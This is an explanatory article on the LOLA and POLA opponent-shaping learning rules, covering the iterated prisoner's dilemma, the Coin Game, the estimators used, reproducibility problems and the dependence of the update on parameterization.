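# Do LOLA and POLA learn to cooperate? Reciprocity among learning agents in partially competitive games

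## What is reciprocity-based cooperation, and why do ordinary learning agents miss it?

LOLA and POLA are training rules for artificial agents that learn while another agent in the same game is learning too. They belong to multi-agent reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which several agents each adjust their behaviour to collect more reward. Foerster, Chen and colleagues introduced LOLA in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2017), and Zhao, Grosse and colleagues reworked it as POLA in *Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2022). Both groups had partially competitive games in mind, which other papers call mixed-motive or general-sum games. The players' interests in these games partly agree and partly conflict, unlike in chess, where one player's gain is the other's loss. *Best Response Shaping* (Aghajohari, Cooijmans and colleagues, 2024) gives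 the example of climate policy, where each of two countries would like the other to limit its carbon emissions but would rather not limit its own.

In partially competitive games, two agents that each follow a standard training method usually end up harming each other, though both would get more reward by cooperating. Two LOLA agents often cooperate, although each still maximises only its own reward. The papers call the other learner the "opponent" even where the agents' interests overlap, though "co-player" is more accurate.

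### The iterated prisoner's dilemma

Most of the experiments use one small game. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players choose at the same moment whether to cooperate or to defect. In the iterated prisoner's dilemma (IPD) the same two players do this over and over, and each can react to what the other did before. Foerster and colleagues use these payoffs, with the player's own payoff first:

| | Co-player cooperates | Co-player defects |
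|---|---|---|
| **Player cooperates** | −1, −1 | −3, 0 |
| **Player defects** | 0, −3 | −2, −2 |

The payoffs are losses, so the best possible score is 0. A player always scores one point more by defecting than by cooperating (0 instead of −1 if the co-player cooperates, −2 instead of −3 if the co-player defects). But if both defect, each gets −2, when they could have had −1 each by cooperating. If the players meet only once, mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium, meaning the only pair of strategies from which neither player can gain by changing strategy alone.

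In the repeated game, a player's objective is its return, the sum of its payoffs over all rounds, with later rounds weighted less. The discount factor is 0.96, so each round counts 96% as much as the one before. This is equivalent to a game that ends with 4% probability after every round and lasts 25 rounds on average. Multiplying the return by 0.04 puts it on the scale of a single round, so permanent mutual cooperation scores −1 and permanent mutual defection scores −2. All the IPD scores below use this scale.

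A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each move in each situation. A memory-one policy depends only on the previous round, so five probabilities of cooperating describe it completely: one for the opening move and one for each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. By convention, the player's own move comes first, so CD means "I cooperated and you defected" and DC means the reverse.

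| Policy | Start | CC | CD | DC | DD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Always defect | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Tit-for-tat | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Tit-for-tat cooperates first and then copies the co-player's last move. Using only one round of memory is less restrictive than it sounds. Foerster and colleagues rely on a theorem by William Press and Freeman Dyson, which shows that a player with a good memory-one policy can in effect limit the whole game to one round of memory.

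### Cooperating only with cooperators

Zhao and colleagues define reciprocity-based cooperation as cooperating if and only if the other player cooperates. Always defecting doesn't meet this definition because it means defecting even against a cooperator, and two players who do it each lose 2 points per round. Always cooperating doesn't meet it either, because it means cooperating even with a defector. This strategy does well against itself, but against a defector it loses 3 points per round while the defector loses nothing.

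Tit-for-tat satisfies both. Two tit-for-tat players cooperate forever and score −1. Against a player who always defects, tit-for-tat loses 3 points in the first round and 2 in each later round, for a score of −2.04, which is 0.04 lower than if it had defected from the start.

The larger benefit of tit-for-tat is that it changes the co-player's incentives. A player facing an unconditional cooperator earns most by defecting in every round. A player facing tit-for-tat scores −1 by always cooperating, −1.92 by always defecting, and about −1.47 by alternating between the two, so even a selfish player does best by cooperating.

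This is why two tit-for-tat players are in equilibrium. A single defection gains one point now and loses two in the next round, when the co-player retaliates, so it is worthwhile only for a player who values the next round less than half as much as this one. With a discount factor of 0.96, players value it far more than that. Lerer and Peysakhovich (2017), in *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning*, deny that the pair is an equilibrium because the best response to tit-for-tat is to cooperate always. But tit-for-tat earns exactly as much against tit-for-tat as constant cooperation does, so the pair is an equilibrium in the ordinary sense. Their objection does hold for a stricter notion, which requires a policy to be the best choice in every situation, including those that normal play never reaches. After one stray defection, two tit-for-tat players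 take turns punishing each other and average −1.5 a round, and the injured player would have done better to forgive.

As long as both players cooperate, neither has a reason to retaliate, so a player's return does not depend on whether it would retaliate if the other defected.

Mutual defection is also an equilibrium, because a player who cooperates with someone who always defects loses a point each time and gets nothing in return. The repeated game has infinitely many equilibria, and game theory alone cannot predict which one two players will reach. For agents that learn, the learning process determines the outcome.

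### Why naive learners defect

The standard learning process is gradient ascent. An agent works out, for each number in its policy, how its return would change if that number rose a little, and then moves all the numbers a small step in the direction that raises the return fastest. Foerster and colleagues call an agent a naive learner if it does this while treating the co-player's policy as fixed. Writing θ₁ and θ₂ for the two players' policy numbers, V₁ for player 1's return and δ for the step size, the naive update is

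θ₁ ← θ₁ + δ · ∇V₁(θ₁, θ₂), where the gradient ∇ is taken over θ₁ only.

In the memory-one IPD, V₁ has an exact formula. The two policies determine a vector p₀, which holds the probabilities of the four outcomes in the first round, and a matrix P, which holds the probabilities of moving from each outcome to the next. With player 1's payoffs in a vector r₁ = (−1, −3, 0, −2), the undivided return is V₁ = p₀ᵀ(I − 0.96·P)⁻¹r₁, where I is the identity matrix. Because the agents can use the exact gradient, a failure to cooperate in this game cannot come from noisy estimates.

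The simplest case already shows the trouble. Suppose both players ignore history, and player 1 cooperates with probability p and player 2 with probability q. Averaging the payoff table over the four outcomes gives player 1

−pq − 3p(1 − q) − 2(1 − p)(1 − q) = 2q − p − 2

per round. The slope in p is −1, whatever q is. Every gradient step therefore lowers p until it reaches zero, and by symmetry the same happens to q. The term 2q shows what player 1 is missing: the co-player's cooperation is worth two points, twice what player 1's own cooperation costs. But player 1 has no influence over q, because player 2 is not reacting to anything.

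Memory changes this only if the co-player reciprocates enough. Wolfe and Plotkin (2026) derive the threshold in *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games*. They study policies that respond only to the co-player's last move, and they measure reciprocity as the probability of cooperating after a cooperation minus the probability of cooperating after a defection. Tit-for-tat scores 1, while always cooperating and always defecting both score 0. If cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by c and raises the other player's by b, then each extra unit of cooperation loses c and brings back b times the co-player's reciprocity, so a player gains from cooperating only when that reciprocity exceeds c/b. In Foerster and colleagues' game, c is 1 and b is 2, so the threshold is one half, or about 0.52 with the discount factor of 0.96.

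Newly initialised agents usually fall far short of this level of reciprocity. A neural network with typical starting weights cooperates with a probability of about 0.5 in every situation, so its reciprocity is about zero. Even if the two probabilities are drawn uniformly at random, only one policy in eight has a reciprocity above one half. Each agent therefore meets a co-player who barely reacts to its actions, gets more reward from defecting, and learns to cooperate less.

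Wolfe and Plotkin's equations contain a second, arguably deeper obstacle. The gradient of a player's return always has the same sign for its probability of cooperating after a cooperation as for its probability of cooperating after a defection. A naive learner therefore raises both probabilities against a strong reciprocator and lowers both against anyone else. It never raises the first while lowering the second, which would move it toward tit-for-tat. Tit-for-tat is valuable because it affects the co-player's later choices, including what the co-player learns to do, and a naive learner's gradient leaves that learning out. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) makes the general point that treating other agents as part of the environment is correct only while their policies stay fixed, so it is wrong in a training run where all the agents are changing at once.

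The experimental results match the algebra. Over 50 training runs with exact gradients, Foerster and colleagues' pairs of naive learners ended with an average score of −1.98, almost exactly the score for permanent mutual defection. Zhao and colleagues reproduced the result in an equivalent game and reported the learned policies. Averaged over 20 runs, naive learners opened with cooperation 2% of the time. They cooperated 19% of the time after mutual cooperation, 7% after either outcome in which only one player cooperated, and 0%, to the nearest percent, after mutual defection. Zhao and colleagues also found that naive learners can reach tit-for-tat if they start close enough to it, but never did so from near-random policies.

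Lerer and Peysakhovich found the same result under conditions more favorable to cooperation. Their memory-one agents began every game as if both had just cooperated, and the researchers varied the temptation to defect. Cooperation emerged reliably only when the temptation was so low that cooperating was the better move even in a single round, which means the game was no longer a dilemma. The researchers describe mutual defection as having the larger basin of attraction, meaning that more starting points lead to it.

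Selfish learning does not always lead to defection. In Wolfe and Plotkin's simulations, a population of 2,500 gradient learners, all playing one another, reached a forgiving version of tit-for-tat when some learned much faster than others. The slow learners stayed highly reciprocal while the rest fell into defection, and enough of them remained to bring the others back to cooperation. With equal learning rates, the same population ended in defection. Isolated pairs, the case that matters for LOLA, also end in defection.

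*Self-Play Q-learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2023) gives a two-player exception to the claim that ordinary learners defect. A Q-learning agent keeps a running estimate of the return from each move in each situation and mostly picks the move with the higher estimate, rather than following the gradient of a policy. The paper proves that under certain conditions such agents can go from always defecting to a cooperative policy named Pavlov, which cooperates if both players made the same move in the last round and defects otherwise. The proof covers only self-play, but experiments without that assumption still produced cooperation most of the time. The claim that ordinary learners defect is therefore safe for pairs of gradient learners that start near random, but should not be extended much further.

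### The Coin Game

In the IPD, cooperating is a single labelled move. Lerer and Peysakhovich devised the Coin Game to remove this simplification. Two players, red and blue, move around a small grid, 5 by 5 in the original and 3 by 3 in Zhao and colleagues' version. Coins appear one at a time, each red or blue, and a player collects a coin by stepping onto it. Collecting any coin earns a player one point, but if the coin is the other player's colour, the other player loses two points.

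Cooperating means leaving the other player's coins alone. If both players do this, each coin earns its owner one point, so each player averages half a point per coin. If both grab everything, each player takes half of all coins and still earns an average of half a point per coin. But a quarter of all coins are in that player's colour and go to the co-player, and the player loses two points for each of them, which brings the expected score to zero.

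The game is harder to learn because cooperation and defection are now sequences of steps. The board also does not show who took which coin earlier, so an agent has to remember this to reciprocate. Its policy is therefore a recurrent neural network, which carries information from one step to the next. The return then has no exact formula, so agents have to estimate their gradients from sampled games.

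As expected, naive learners fail to cooperate here. Foerster and colleagues' naive pairs picked up coins regardless of colour, as did Lerer and Peysakhovich's selfishly trained agents, which averaged 2 points per game against each other.

### Why not share the rewards?

Training each agent on the sum of both players' rewards removes the pull towards defection, but it also teaches the agent to cooperate with everyone, including defectors. For the history-free players above, the sum is p + q − 4, and its slope in p is +1 whatever the other player does.

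Lerer and Peysakhovich found that Coin Game agents trained on summed rewards earned 68 points each when they played one another, compared with 2 points for selfish pairs. When these cooperators played a selfish agent, they lost 56 points and the selfish agent gained 109. Aghajohari, Duque and colleagues (2024) write in *Learning with Opponent Q-Learning Awareness* that naive learners come to always defect when their rewards are separate and to always cooperate when their rewards are shared, and that neither is desirable. For this reason, Zhao and colleagues exclude methods that change the agents' objective from their comparisons.

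Unconditional cooperators also teach a learning agent to be selfish. When Lerer and Peysakhovich paired a fresh selfish learner with a fixed cooperator, the learner learned to take all the coins. It learned to cooperate when they paired it with an agent they had built to reciprocate. The reciprocating agent has two ready-made policies, one cooperative and one selfish. At each step it estimates how much the co-player has just gained by departing from cooperation, and keeps a running total. Once the total passes a threshold, the agent plays selfishly for long enough to make the co-player lose more than it gained, then returns to cooperating. A partner that cooperated with this agent earned 65 points, while one that took every coin it could earned 32.

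So reciprocity works in the Coin Game, and a selfish learner responds to it. But here the designers decided what counts as cooperation, trained a policy for it, and wrote the switching rule by hand. Foerster and colleagues argue that this limits how far the method can generalise. LOLA keeps each agent's selfish reward and changes only the learning step, so that the agent also accounts for how its behaviour will change what the co-player learns next.

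## How does LOLA make a selfish learner reciprocate?

A LOLA agent works out how its return would change if it altered its policy and the co-player then took one learning step in response. In the IPD, with this one-step lookahead, a pair of agents that would otherwise defect usually learns to play something close to tit-for-tat.

### The update, step by step

The LOLA agent is player 1. As before, θ₁ and θ₂ are the numbers in the two players' policies, and V₁ and V₂ are their returns. The symbols ∇₁ and ∇₂ stand for gradients with respect to θ₁ and θ₂.

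Player 1 begins with a forecast of player 2's next learning step. Foerster and colleagues assume that player 2 is a naive learner, so the forecast is

Δθ₂ = η · ∇₂V₂(θ₁, θ₂),

where η is the step size that player 1 attributes to player 2. Later papers call η the look-ahead rate. The forecast depends on θ₁ as well as θ₂, because what player 2 can gain by changing its policy depends on how player 1 plays. Player 1 can therefore change what player 2 learns by changing its own policy.

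Player 1 then tries to raise V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂), its return after player 2 has taken the step. Foerster and colleagues simplify this with a first-order Taylor expansion, which treats V₁ as a straight line over the short distance that player 2 moves:

V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂) ≈ V₁(θ₁, θ₂) + (Δθ₂)ᵀ ∇₂V₁(θ₁, θ₂).

The last part multiplies each change in player 2's policy by player 1's gain per unit of that change, and adds up the results.

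To improve its policy, player 1 differentiates this expression over θ₁. That produces three terms:

- **The naive gradient, ∇₁V₁.** This is the whole of a naive learner's update.
- **The adjustment term, (∇₁∇₂V₁)Δθ₂.** It fits player 1's policy to the co-player it expects to meet after the step, and takes the step itself as given.
- **The shaping term, η(∇₂V₁)ᵀ∇₁∇₂V₂.** It changes player 1's policy so that player 2's step comes out better for player 1.

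Foerster and colleagues drop the adjustment term because they want to focus on shaping, and they leave its effect for later work. Their learning rule is

θ₁ ← θ₁ + δ · ∇₁V₁ + δη · (∇₂V₁)ᵀ ∇₁∇₂V₂.

The shaping term is the product of two effects. The first, ∇₂V₁, is how player 2's policy affects player 1's return. The second, ∇₁∇₂V₂, is how player 1's policy affects player 2's gradient, and therefore what player 2 has an incentive to learn. OpenAI's announcement of the method, *Learning to model other minds* (2017), uses two agents called Alice and Bob to explain that the product measures how Alice can change Bob's learning step to increase her own reward.

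The rule uses player 2's return only to predict what player 2 will learn. Player 1 gains nothing from player 2 being better off. OpenAI describes the agents as acting from "a self-interest that incorporates the goals of others", which is accurate only if "incorporates" means "takes into account when predicting".

To apply the rule, player 1 also needs to know player 2's policy parameters, rewards and learning rule, and to guess its step size. When two LOLA agents meet, each wrongly assumes that the other is a naive learner.

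Later researchers often skip the Taylor expansion and differentiate V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂) directly. Zhao and colleagues found that this direct version was easier to program and usually gave better and more consistent results. In *COLA*, Willi, Letcher and colleagues (2022) compared it with an expansion that keeps all three terms. In the small games they tested, the two versions behaved differently only in Chicken, where players head for a collision and do terribly if neither swerves. With a high look-ahead rate, agents using the expansion crashed and agents using the direct version swerved.

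### A worked example

Suppose player 2 cooperates with a constant probability q in every round. Player 1 cooperates with probability a if player 2 cooperated in the last round, and with probability b if player 2 defected. Player 1's reciprocity is then a − b. Leaving out the opening round and discounting, player 1 cooperates in a fraction aq + b(1 − q) of rounds, and the IPD payoffs give the average scores

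V₁ = 2q − [aq + b(1 − q)] − 2

V₂ = 2[aq + b(1 − q)] − q − 2.

The slope of V₂ in q is 2(a − b) − 1, so player 2 gains from cooperating more only if a − b exceeds 1/2, the reciprocity threshold Wolfe and Plotkin derived for these payoffs.

Now suppose both players start by choosing their moves at random, with a = b = q = 1/2. Player 1's naive gradient is −q for a and −(1 − q) for b, which gives (−0.5, −0.5). A naive learner therefore lowers both probabilities and moves toward constant defection.

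The shaping term is the product of two effects and η. The first is the effect of q on player 1's return, 2 − (a − b). This equals 2 at the starting point, so player 2's cooperation is worth two points to player 1. The second is the effect of a and b on player 2's slope. That slope is 2(a − b) − 1, so each unit of a raises it by 2 and each unit of b lowers it by 2. The shaping term is therefore (+4η, −4η).

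Player 1's full gradient is therefore −0.5 + 4η for a and −0.5 − 4η for b. The gradient for b is always negative, so player 1 always learns to cooperate less after defection. The gradient for a is positive only if η is greater than 1/8. Above that value, player 1 also learns to cooperate more after cooperation, a combination that a naive learner's gradient can never produce.

With η = 1/4, δ = 0.1 and player 2 held at q = 1/2, a and b are 0.55 and 0.35 after one step, 0.59 and 0.21 after two, and about 0.62 and 0.08 after three. Now that a − b is 0.54, player 2's selfish gradient favors more cooperation, even though player 2 is still a naive learner. Player 1 doesn't need to raise a all the way to 1, because player 2 will keep gaining from cooperation as long as a − b stays above 1/2.

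In the example, player 1 forecasts that q will fall from 1/2 to 1/2 − η, and the adjustment term is (+η, −η).

| Terms in player 1's update | Change in a | Change in b | a rises if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive gradient only | −1/2 | −1/2 | never |
| Naive gradient and adjustment term | −1/2 + η | −1/2 − η | never |
| Naive gradient and shaping term (LOLA as first published) | −1/2 + 4η | −1/2 − 4η | η > 1/8 |
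| All three terms | −1/2 + 5η | −1/2 − 5η | η > 1/10 |

The second row contains "never" because η cannot exceed 1/2 here without making the forecast for q negative. An agent with only the adjustment term expects player 2 to defect more often. It therefore expects fewer occasions on which cooperating after cooperation will lower its payoff, but that never gives it a reason to cooperate.

Letcher, Foerster and colleagues ran this comparison in the full memory-one IPD in *Stable Opponent Shaping in Differentiable Games* (2018). They call the rule in the second row LookAhead, and trace it to a 2010 paper by Chongjie Zhang and Victor Lesser. LookAhead agents mostly defected, as did naive learners. Agents with all three terms mostly learned tit-for-tat and lost close to 1 point per round, the score for mutual cooperation. Predicting the co-player's next step wasn't enough to produce cooperation,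 and LookAhead lacks only the shaping term, so this is good evidence that the shaping term causes the cooperation.

### When the shaping term is too weak, or zero

The shaping term vanishes if the players meet only once. As with the history-free players above, the slope of player 2's return is then −1 whatever player 1 does. Player 1 can raise or lower player 2's return but cannot change what player 2 gains by cooperating, so ∇₁∇₂V₂ is zero and a LOLA agent learns to defect just as a naive learner does. The same happens in a repeated game if neither player's policy can react to the past. LOLA therefore finds policies that reward cooperation where they exist, but does not make agents cooperative in general.

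In the repeated game, the size of η matters. Adding the discount factor of 0.96 to the worked example leaves the threshold at 1/8, because discounting shrinks the naive gradient and the shaping term by the same proportion. The threshold does depend on the units of the scores, which are per round above. If the agents use the full discounted return, which is 25 times larger, the naive gradient grows by a factor of 25 and the shaping term by a factor of 625, so the threshold drops to 1/200. The threshold also depends on how the policy is encoded. With log-odds instead of probabilities, the per-round threshold is 2.

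Experiments show the same dependence. Willi and colleagues found that every method they tried in the IPD, including LOLA, ended in mutual defection at a look-ahead rate of 0.03. Letcher and colleagues had used a rate of 1 when they found tit-for-tat. Zhao and colleagues report that from near-random starting policies, and with η large enough, LOLA always moved the policy towards cooperating if and only if the co-player had just cooperated, which is how a and b move in the example.

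A larger η makes the forecast less accurate, though, because the Taylor expansion holds only for small steps. Yet the shaping term overcomes the naive gradient only if the assumed step is large enough. The rule doesn't guarantee that any η meets both conditions, and η need not match the co-player's actual step size. In practice researchers choose η by trial, so "LOLA learns tit-for-tat" is a claim about LOLA with a well-chosen η.

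### Estimating the shaping term from play

All of this assumes that player 1 has a formula for both returns. When there is no formula, as in the Coin Game, Foerster and colleagues have the agents play a large batch of games with fixed policies, record them, and update the policies only between batches. They compare this to a fleet of self-driving cars, whose maker collects driving data and sends out a new policy from time to time.

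The standard way to estimate a gradient from such records is the policy gradient. For each move, the agent computes the direction to shift its policy numbers that would make that move more likely. It then weights each direction by the reward that followed the move and averages the results. Shifting the policy numbers along this average makes moves that tended to come before high rewards more likely.

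The shaping term needs a second derivative, ∇₁∇₂V₂, which involves both players' moves. Writing s₁ and s₂ for the sums of those directions over all of player 1's and player 2's moves up to round t, the estimate is

∇₁∇₂V₂ = average over games of Σₜ 0.96ᵗ · (player 2's reward in round t) · s₁ s₂ᵀ.

The product form is possible because the players choose their moves independently. If player 2 tends to do well when it cooperates and player 1 responds by cooperating, the average reflects that connection. The estimate is correct on average, but each game contributes a product of two noisy sums, so an estimate from a small batch can be badly wrong. Foerster and colleagues used batches of 4,000. OpenAI lists as one drawback that LOLA works best with large batches and complete games, and so uses a lot of memory and computing time.

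The second problem was programming the second derivative. Deep learning software differentiates formulas automatically, but a batch of recorded games is not a formula in the policy's parameters. Programmers therefore use a surrogate loss, a stand-in formula whose gradient equals the policy gradient. To get this first derivative right, the surrogate loss treats the sampled rewards as fixed numbers, which removes some of the connections that a second derivative needs.

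*DiCE* (Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues, 2018) gives a small example of the error. Suppose a coin lands heads with probability θ, and the cost is 1 − θ for heads and 1 + θ for tails. The expected cost is 1 + θ − 2θ², so its second derivative is −4, but differentiating the surrogate loss twice gives −2.

The loss is worse in LOLA because a policy-gradient step for player 2 treats player 1 as part of the environment. The usual formula for the step doesn't contain θ₁, so player 1 can't differentiate the step with respect to θ₁. This is why the first version of LOLA used a Taylor expansion and a second derivative worked out by hand.

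DiCE solves the problem by multiplying each reward by exp(τ − τ*), where τ is the sum of the log-probabilities of all the moves that could have influenced that reward, and τ* is a copy of τ that the software treats as a constant. Since τ and τ* are equal, the factor is 1 and the reward keeps its value. Differentiating the factor gives the factor times the gradient of τ, which is what the policy gradient requires. Because the factor is still there after differentiation, the second and all higher derivatives are also correct.

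With DiCE, player 1 can simulate the co-player's learning directly:

1. Make a copy of player 2's policy.
2. Play a batch of games against the copy and give it a naive learning step, while keeping track of how that step depends on θ₁. Repeat this as many times as desired.
3. Play a new batch against the updated copy.
4. Differentiate player 1's return in that batch through the entire chain of steps, and update only player 1's policy.

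This version, LOLA-DiCE, includes all three terms and can look several learning steps ahead, where the original could look only one. In the DiCE paper, Foerster and colleagues checked the estimator against the exact formula for the IPD. With 100,000 samples, its estimates correlated at 0.999 with the true first derivatives and at 0.97 with the true second derivatives. They also trained agents with batches of only 64 games. Over five runs, LOLA-DiCE agents reached high joint returns, while the original LOLA did not learn stably with so little data.

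The smaller batch meant LOLA needed much less computation, but it may be less dependable than those five runs suggest. *A Theoretical Understanding of Gradient Bias in Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2021) notes that the official LOLA-DiCE code runs its experiment with one fixed random seed, the number that determines every chance event in a training run. With the default settings, other seeds gave very different results. Over ten seeds, the main problem was noise in the estimated second derivatives, and a poor estimate of the co-player's simulated step could make the method fail. Noise was also the weakness of the first version, and DiCE only reduces it.

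### Learning without seeing the co-player's policy

In most realistic settings, player 1 cannot read the numbers in player 2's policy. Foerster and colleagues therefore tested a version with opponent modelling. Player 1 watches player 2's moves and estimates the policy that would make those moves most probable. It then uses the estimated policy's numbers in place of θ₂ in the LOLA update. Since player 2 keeps learning, player 1 keeps refitting its model to the most recent games.

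The model can match player 2's behaviour closely without matching its weights, because many different sets of weights make a neural network behave the same way. For instance, reordering the units in a layer doesn't change the network's output. But player 2's learning step depends on its actual weights, so even a model that predicts its moves perfectly may mispredict how it learns. Foerster and colleagues found that modelling made the gradients noisier and more biased. Player 1 still needs to know player 2's rewards and what kind of network it uses. OpenAI leaves inferring these from observation to future work.

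### Results in the iterated games

Foerster and colleagues trained 50 pairs of naive learners and 50 pairs of LOLA learners in the IPD with exact gradients, and the same number of each with gradients estimated from samples.

| Pair | Gradients | Tit-for-tat | Average return | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | Exact | 20.8% | −1.98 | 0.14 |
| LOLA | Exact | 81.0% | −1.06 | 0.19 |
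| Naive | Sampled | 20.0% | −1.98 | 0.00 |
| LOLA | Sampled | 66.4% | −1.17 | 0.34 |

The returns are the clearest evidence. LOLA pairs with exact gradients averaged −1.06, close to the −1 of full cooperation. The average would be the same if 3 of the 50 pairs defected throughout and the other 47 always cooperated. With sampled gradients, the average is equivalent to 8 or 9 of 50 pairs defecting throughout.

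The tit-for-tat percentages are harder to interpret. Naive pairs score about 20%, although their average return was −1.98 and the plotted policies show them defecting in nearly every situation. If a fifth of these pairs had played tit-for-tat with each other, their average return would have been at least −1.8. LOLA's 81% is therefore safer to read as a sign that its policies resemble tit-for-tat far more than naive ones do. It is probably not the share of runs in which both agents ended up playing tit-for-tat.

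The learned policies support that reading. In most runs with exact gradients, their probabilities were close to those of tit-for-tat, even after rounds in which only one agent defected.

Other groups have since obtained the exact-gradient result. *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games* (2026) reports −1.04 for LOLA pairs and −1.98 for naive pairs, in a check of its own version against the original. Zhao and colleagues stored each policy as a table of five numbers, and the averages over 20 runs all matched tit-for-tat to two decimals. This held in all five versions of the game they tried, including the harshest, where cooperating gave the co-player only about 1.2 times what the cooperator gave up. These results are for the best settings they found, and LOLA did much worse when the policy was a neural network.

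LOLA's learning rule, which produces cooperation in another game, makes agents cautious in matching pennies, a purely competitive game. Two players each show heads or tails, and one wins if the coins match while the other wins if they differ. The only equilibrium is for both to choose at random with equal probability. With exact gradients, Foerster and colleagues' LOLA agents reached it in 98.8% of cases and naive learners in none. With sampled gradients, the figures were 93.2% and 13.2%. Naive learners tended towards nearly fixed choices, which are easy to exploit, and then kept reacting to each other without settling. Foerster and colleagues suggest that a LOLA agent avoids this because it anticipates that leaning towards heads, though it might win more now, would teach the co-player how to win.

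Foerster and colleagues also entered LOLA in a round-robin tournament against four older learning algorithms. Two were forms of Q-learning. The other two adjusted their policies directly in small steps, and one of these learned faster when it was losing. Each pair played 1,000 episodes of 200 rounds. LOLA had the highest average return in the IPD and finished near the middle in matching pennies.

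The tournament shows that LOLA can do well against learners that break its assumptions, since none of its four rivals takes the gradient step that LOLA predicts. But all four came from a single 2002 paper, and none tries to influence what its co-player learns. LOLA's high average return also doesn't show that it cooperated with them, because an agent can score well in the IPD by getting others to cooperate more than it does, and LOLA does earn more than a naive learner when the two are paired.

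### The Coin Game and its bug

Foerster and colleagues used the Coin Game to test whether LOLA works with neural networks when cooperation takes many moves. They trained ten pairs of agents under each condition, using recurrent networks with 32 hidden units. About 80% of the coins that LOLA agents collected were of their own colour. With opponent modelling, the share was about 60% and training was less stable. For naive learners, which ignored colour, it was about 50%.

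These percentages overstate the cooperation. If a share m of the collected coins match the collector's colour, each player earns an average of m − 1/2 points per coin. At 80%, each player gets 0.3, or three fifths of the 0.5 that full cooperation earns. At 60%, each gets 0.1, or one fifth. So LOLA with opponent modelling still increased cooperation, but most of the benefit was lost. The colour share also doesn't measure how the agents would have treated a defector.

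More fundamentally, Zhao and colleagues report in their appendix that bugs in the original program make the published Coin Game results irreproducible. In the one bug they describe, the program always gave the coin to the red agent when both agents stepped on it at the same moment. This put the blue agent at a disadvantage and changed what each agent could gain by racing for a coin. In Zhao and colleagues' own version, both agents collect the coin in a tie.

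We can't tell from this how much the 80% would change in a corrected game. Zhao and colleagues warn against comparing their LOLA results with the originals, because they also used LOLA-DiCE, shorter games and a different network. *Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (2022) leaves LOLA-DiCE out of its Coin Game comparison, citing earlier work in which the method achieved nothing significant even in a simplified version with fully cooperative rewards. The IPD results do not depend on this program, and the replications support them. But the Coin Game result, the main evidence that LOLA scales beyond five-number policies, is best treated as unconfirmed.

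### The second-order test

If LOLA improves on naive learning by predicting the co-player's learning step, a more sophisticated agent might exploit LOLA in the same way. Foerster and colleagues tested this with second-order LOLA, which predicts that the co-player will take a LOLA step instead of a naive one. A third-order agent would expect a second-order co-player, and so on. They wanted to know whether agents would have a reason to start such an arms race.

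A second-order agent needs third derivatives, which are very noisy when estimated from samples. The test therefore used only the IPD, with exact gradients. Against a LOLA agent, the three kinds of learner earned:

| Learner facing a LOLA agent | Its return |
|---|---|
| Naive | −1.54 |
| LOLA | −1.04 |
| Second-order LOLA | −1.17 |

An agent that knows its co-player uses LOLA does best by using LOLA too. If it switches to second-order LOLA, it loses 0.13 points per round, and its co-player's score also falls, from −1.04 to −1.14. Replacing naive learning with LOLA raised an agent's score against every co-player in the test. Foerster and colleagues therefore suggest that two LOLA agents may be in a stable equilibrium among learning rules, meaning that neither would gain by switching to another rule of this kind.

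Foerster and colleagues present this result as preliminary, and it is narrow. It covers one game, one step size for the agents' own updates and one type of attacker, and the reported differences have no error bars. Most importantly, the attacker was a gradient learner that improved its policy by small local steps. Foerster and colleagues acknowledge that an adversary could instead search all possible policies for one that exploits a LOLA agent, and they expect such exploits to exist unless LOLA is itself an equilibrium strategy. *Model-Free Opponent Shaping* later reported the first learning algorithm to exploit LOLA, and that algorithm uses no higher-order derivatives.

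## Why does LOLA fail with neural networks, and what does POLA change?

LOLA's best results in the IPD come from agents that store their policy as a table of five numbers. When Zhao and colleagues replaced the table with a small neural network, keeping the same game and exact gradients, LOLA agents often learned to defect all the time. They failed even though a network can express tit-for-tat as well as a table can, because LOLA's learning step depends on the policy parameterization (how an agent encodes its policy in numbers) as well as on how the policy behaves.

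### One policy, two encodings

Zhao and colleagues show this most directly with two networks of two hidden units each. The networks had different weights, chosen so that in any given situation, both cooperated with the same probability. After one LOLA update with the same step sizes, their policies were very different.

Their other demonstration needs no network. It starts from a table of log-odds, which are numbers that can take any value and that a fixed formula turns into probabilities between 0 and 1. A higher number means more cooperation. Zhao and colleagues changed the encoding so that the number for CD ("I cooperated and you defected") also affects the other four situations:

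- log-odds of cooperating after CD = θ_CD
- log-odds of cooperating after CC = θ_CC − 2θ_CD, and likewise for DC, DD and the opening move.

This is an invertible change of basis, so the new table can represent every policy the old one could, and adding or subtracting 2θ_CD converts between them. But with this encoding LOLA never found tit-for-tat. In the standard game, the agents learned to cooperate with probability 0.96 after CD and 0.00 in every other state.

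That odd policy makes sense given the encoding. Raising θ_CD lowers cooperation in four situations, and by twice as much as it raises cooperation after CD. So if the gradient points towards less cooperation in those four situations, the fastest way to reduce it is to raise θ_CD, which also increases cooperation after CD. That increase has little effect on the agents' returns because they both open with defection and keep defecting, so they hardly ever reach CD.

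### Why gradients depend on the encoding

The direction that raises the return fastest depends on how the agent measures distance. Gradient ascent uses Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes in the parameters. Encoding the same policies with different parameters therefore changes which policies count as close to the current one.

Suppose an agent stores a number x and cooperates with probability 10x. The return changes ten times as fast with x as with the probability, so a gradient step moves x ten times as far as it would move the probability if the agent stored that directly. Each unit of x also counts for ten units of probability, so the same step size changes the agent's behaviour 100 times as much. *Accelerating Natural Gradient with Higher-Order Invariance* (2018) calls this dependence on parameterization "notorious", and it affects all ordinary gradient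 descent.

A poor encoding is often tolerable when an agent learns alone, because it may only slow learning. But the IPD has many equilibria, and an encoding that changes the learning path can also change which equilibrium the agents reach.

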